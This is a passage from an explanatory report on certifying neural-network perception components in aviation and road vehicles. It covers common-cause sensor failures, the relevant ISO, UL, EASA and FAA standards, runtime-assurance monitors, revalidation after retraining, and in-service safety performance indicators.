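The difficulty is then showing that the channels fail independently. To stay below one in a billion, they can share at most one failure in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, confirming this from experience would require observing about 30,000 failures with none shared. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that would take 3 billion hours of operation, so redundancy alone does not make the target testable.

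Engineers have to cover the rest by analysis, searching for shared power supplies, wiring, software, weather and maintenance errors, and then removing or separating them. Airliner rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable engineers estimate that failure to be.

Conventional software needs a different kind of evidence because it doesn't wear out. It fails whenever it meets an input that its programmers handled wrongly, so developers don't normally give it a failure rate. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and run tests that exercise the code's structure, with the strictest checks at level A. According to exida (2025), a safety certification company, car makers also analyse hardware quantitatively and software qualitatively.

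### Where a learned component strains the argument

Requirements cannot be traced this way in a neural network, because no identifiable group of its parameters implements a particular requirement. The FAA adds that failure mode and effects analysis is difficult because engineers may not be able to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

Measuring coverage, the share of the program that the tests exercise, doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input activates all of a network's neurons to some degree. One test image can therefore produce 100% coverage, even though the network could still go wrong in many ways on the next image.

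A network's measured accuracy depends on which inputs developers test it on. The GE study used a small network trained on about 179,000 simulated images from morning, afternoon, overcast and night conditions. The network's error score was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night. The average error would be 6.4 for an operator with equal numbers of landings in each condition, but 15.7 for one that flies only at night.

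Redundancy is also harder to justify. Three cameras in different places protect against one broken lens, but three networks trained on similar images may all mistake the same painted marking for the centreline. Because their outputs would agree, the alarm would not go off. The images in the GE study came only from a right-wing camera, so the networks for the other two cameras would need separate data and tests.

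Paul and colleagues structure their argument around three *overarching properties*, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative way to approve such software. *Intent* means the requirements describe what the users actually need. *Correctness* means the component meets those requirements under foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means nothing in the component beyond the requirements has an unacceptable effect.

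Innocuity is the hardest property to show because engineers can't find and delete the unwanted parts of a network's parameters, as programmers can with code that nobody asked for. Paul and colleagues therefore require engineers to identify every way the network could contribute to a hazard and to address each one, either in the network's requirements or in the system that receives its output. A filter blocks unfamiliar images, but only the receiving system can catch a wrong answer produced from a normal-looking image.

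The argument is sound if the list of failures is complete. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove mathematically for systems that operate in the real world. That is a serious weakness for a level A function, but if the assumption is written down, the assessor at least knows to check it.

### What the road standards require

The four main road documents cover different parts of the problem, and a certificate for one says little about the others.

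| Document | What an assessor can expect on sensor faults |
| --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 (2018 edition) | Analysis of malfunctions, evidence that the system detects them, and a reaction before the hazard develops |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Conditions such as glare that defeat a working sensor, and a search for unknown ones |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety requirements, data and tests for learned components, plus monitoring in use |
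| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | A complete safety case for the autonomous vehicle, with indicators that test its claims in service |

ISO 26262 assigns *automotive safety integrity levels* from A to D, with D the strictest. For level D, the usual target is fewer than one random hardware failure per 100 million hours. A lidar's electronics can meet this target even if fog blinds the lidar every winter, because the calculation counts only random hardware failures, and blindness in fog is an insufficiency.

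To judge whether the system is safe enough in fog, the assessor needs the developers' ISO 21448 evidence. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level and to find as many unknown ones as they can. They can't find them all, so the assessor should examine how they searched and how often they were still finding new problems when they stopped.

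ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to learned components. ISO can issue a PAS, or "publicly available specification", faster than a full standard, but has to review it within a few years. UL 4600 has the widest scope of the four and suits the row-by-row method because it is organised around the safety case. None of the four documents provides the fault list for a particular car.

### Where the aviation documents stand

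No regulator or standards body has yet decided how to approve a learned component whose failure could be catastrophic. European regulators are writing general rules first, while US regulators are learning from individual projects.

The European regulator, EASA, published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. NPA 2025-07 can therefore help engineers prepare a safety case, but complying with it does not mean a system is approved.

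EASA also publishes a concept paper that describes the evidence it expects. Issue 2, published in 2024, requires tests under foreseeable conditions, including small input disturbances and abnormal situations. Proposed Issue 3, released in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August.

For sensor faults, the most practical European guidance is a list of questions that EASA (2026) presented to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific in September. An assessor can use them to find out whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and rare cases, how it connects to the safety assessment, and how the operator will detect declining performance after deployment.

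The industry standard ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983, is meant to give both regulators a common method. It was still a draft in late October 2026, when EUROCAE's WG-114 listed a target publication date of 31 December, pushed back from June. The standard's supporting documents are due in June 2027.

SAE International and EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits its first edition to networks that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The first edition also excludes anything above level C, so it could not cover the GE runway system. The draft treats sensors and other supporting hardware as *random hardware*, meaning parts that fail by chance at a measurable rate. That description fits a broken image sensor but not low sun, which affects every camera at once. An assessor should check that the operating conditions and test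 data cover glare and dirt.

The FAA expects its existing rules for aircraft systems to be adequate for networks that stay fixed in service, because those rules require a system to do its job and keep the effects of failures acceptable. However, it considers its software and hardware guidance inadequate for these networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the properties the FAA wants applicants to measure, including expected error, completeness of the training data and *sensitivity*, the change in output when the input changes slightly. Sensitivity is the most relevant to sensor faults, but applicants also need to measure the effect of large disturbances, such as mud covering a lens.

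Collins Aerospace agreed with the FAA on a way to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. This is a low starting point, because the function is only level D and a pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The agreement is a useful precedent for the paperwork, but it provides little evidence about a network that steers an aircraft from camera images.

### Extending the old methods or adding a safeguard

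Engineers disagree about whether they can extend existing assurance methods to learned components or should always keep such components behind a conventional safeguard.

The case for extension starts from the fact that a trained network, once fixed, is a mathematical function that always produces the same output from the same image. Developers can define the range of inputs, control the training data, measure errors on separate data and verify the software that runs the network by conventional means. EASA calls this *learning assurance*, and ED-324 follows the same approach. The weak point is the range of inputs, because even a tiny camera image has far more possible versions than anyone can test, and a damaged sensor can produce images outside the defined range.

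Runtime assurance is a conventional safeguard that avoids the need to predict every network error. A monitor switches to a simpler controller before the vehicle leaves a safe region. The FAA is interested but cautious. In its roadmap, the agency asks whether designers can build the monitor's model correctly, and why the backup isn't the main system if it can guarantee safety. A reasonable answer to the second question is that a backup can be safe without being useful. For example, a car that stops whenever an echo is unclear will have few collisions but won't get passengers to their destinations.

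The objection about the monitor is harder to answer, especially for perception. A monitor can check a learned flight controller by measuring the aircraft's speed and attitude. But when a network finds the runway in an image, the monitor needs another source for the runway's position, such as a radio beam or precise satellite navigation. The network adds little if that source is always available, and if the network is meant to take over when the source fails, the monitor will fail at the same time.

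The aviation documents also do not accept a safeguard as a substitute for other safety work. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not lower a network's required level just because the network is part of a larger system, and the FAA did not allow Collins such a reduction. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), another report for the FAA, examined runtime assurance and still recommended new standards specific to AI.

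The two approaches work best together. The GE design tests and filters the networks and also compares their outputs in conventional software. For functions at levels A and B, where no agreed method exists for the network alone, a safeguard with its own sensor currently provides the stronger argument for safety. Where no such sensor exists, it is sensible to restrict the system to conditions in which an alert pilot can take over in time.

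### What a change reopens

A safety case applies to one configuration of hardware, software and operating conditions. After a change, engineers need to find every row whose evidence depended on what changed. For the turned camera, such changes include a new camera model, a different mounting, a retrained network, a new alarm threshold and a higher landing speed.

Removing a part can invalidate rows of the failure analysis that don't list that part's failure. When Amazon left the squat switches off the MK30, it removed a possible source of switch faults but also an independent check against false altitude readings. A later software update made such readings more likely. Each change could look minor if assessed separately.

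The effects of retraining a neural network are harder to trace than those of editing conventional code, where a programmer can often show which functions a change affects. Retraining can alter every parameter, so a version that handles glare better may handle mud worse. The FAA therefore expects developers to repeat the safety assurance for each new version, and notes that this limits how often they can update.

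Ruling out a failure probability above 5% takes 59 passes per fault, so testing all 94 faults in Possenti and colleagues' toolkit would take 5,546 runs per update, at just one severity and in one traffic situation. Manufacturers will have to do most of these runs in simulation. They can reserve road tests for the faults whose simulation results changed and for a random sample of the rest, in case the simulator missed a change.

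Hardware changes also need review, even when the network stays the same. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA expects an impact analysis if the computer that runs the network changes. A slower processor can deliver a correct output too late. Paul and colleagues list sensor updates and new calibrations as causes of unfamiliar input, so even a better camera can make an existing network perform worse.

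### Finding faults that nobody listed

Accidents are a poor way to discover missing rows. They are rare, and records can be incomplete, as the under-reporting in Tesla's crash data shows. Smaller irregularities are more common and often appear earlier. The most useful records are:

- disagreements between sensors that were too small or too brief to trigger an alarm;
- takeovers and emergency stops for which no sensor reported a fault;
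- sensors that a workshop replaced but then found to be working;
- errors that cluster around one software version, supplier, place or kind of weather.

To interpret each event, engineers need the raw sensor data from before and after it. If the log contains only the final object list, they cannot tell whether the camera or the network missed a cyclist.

Developers can turn an assumption in the safety case into a *safety performance indicator*, a measurement with a limit. Suppose the case assumes that one camera disagrees with the other two on 1 landing in 10,000. The operator should then see about 10 disagreements in 100,000 landings. If the assumption is correct, the probability of seeing 25 or more is about 1 in 20,000, so a count of 25 gives the operator a reason to investigate before anyone is hurt. A drafting proposal on GlobalAutoRegs includes such indicators in the monitoring of automated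 cars.

This method misses errors that all the sensors share, because the sensors still agree with each other. To catch these errors, the operator needs an outside reference. A fleet operator, for example, can compare where different cars place the same road sign. If one car consistently places the sign 30 centimetres too far left, its calibration is probably off, but if every car does so after an update, the update is the more likely cause.

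Such monitoring is still at an early stage for road vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes in-use safety assessment as "conceptual, not yet operational", although sensors wear and software changes throughout a vehicle's life.

The data are also useful only if someone is required to act on them. Boeing and many airlines knew about the altimeter faults before Turkish Airlines flight 1951 crashed. An assessor should therefore check who receives each indicator, what value triggers a review of the fault analysis, and who has the authority to restrict or ground the fleet during that review.
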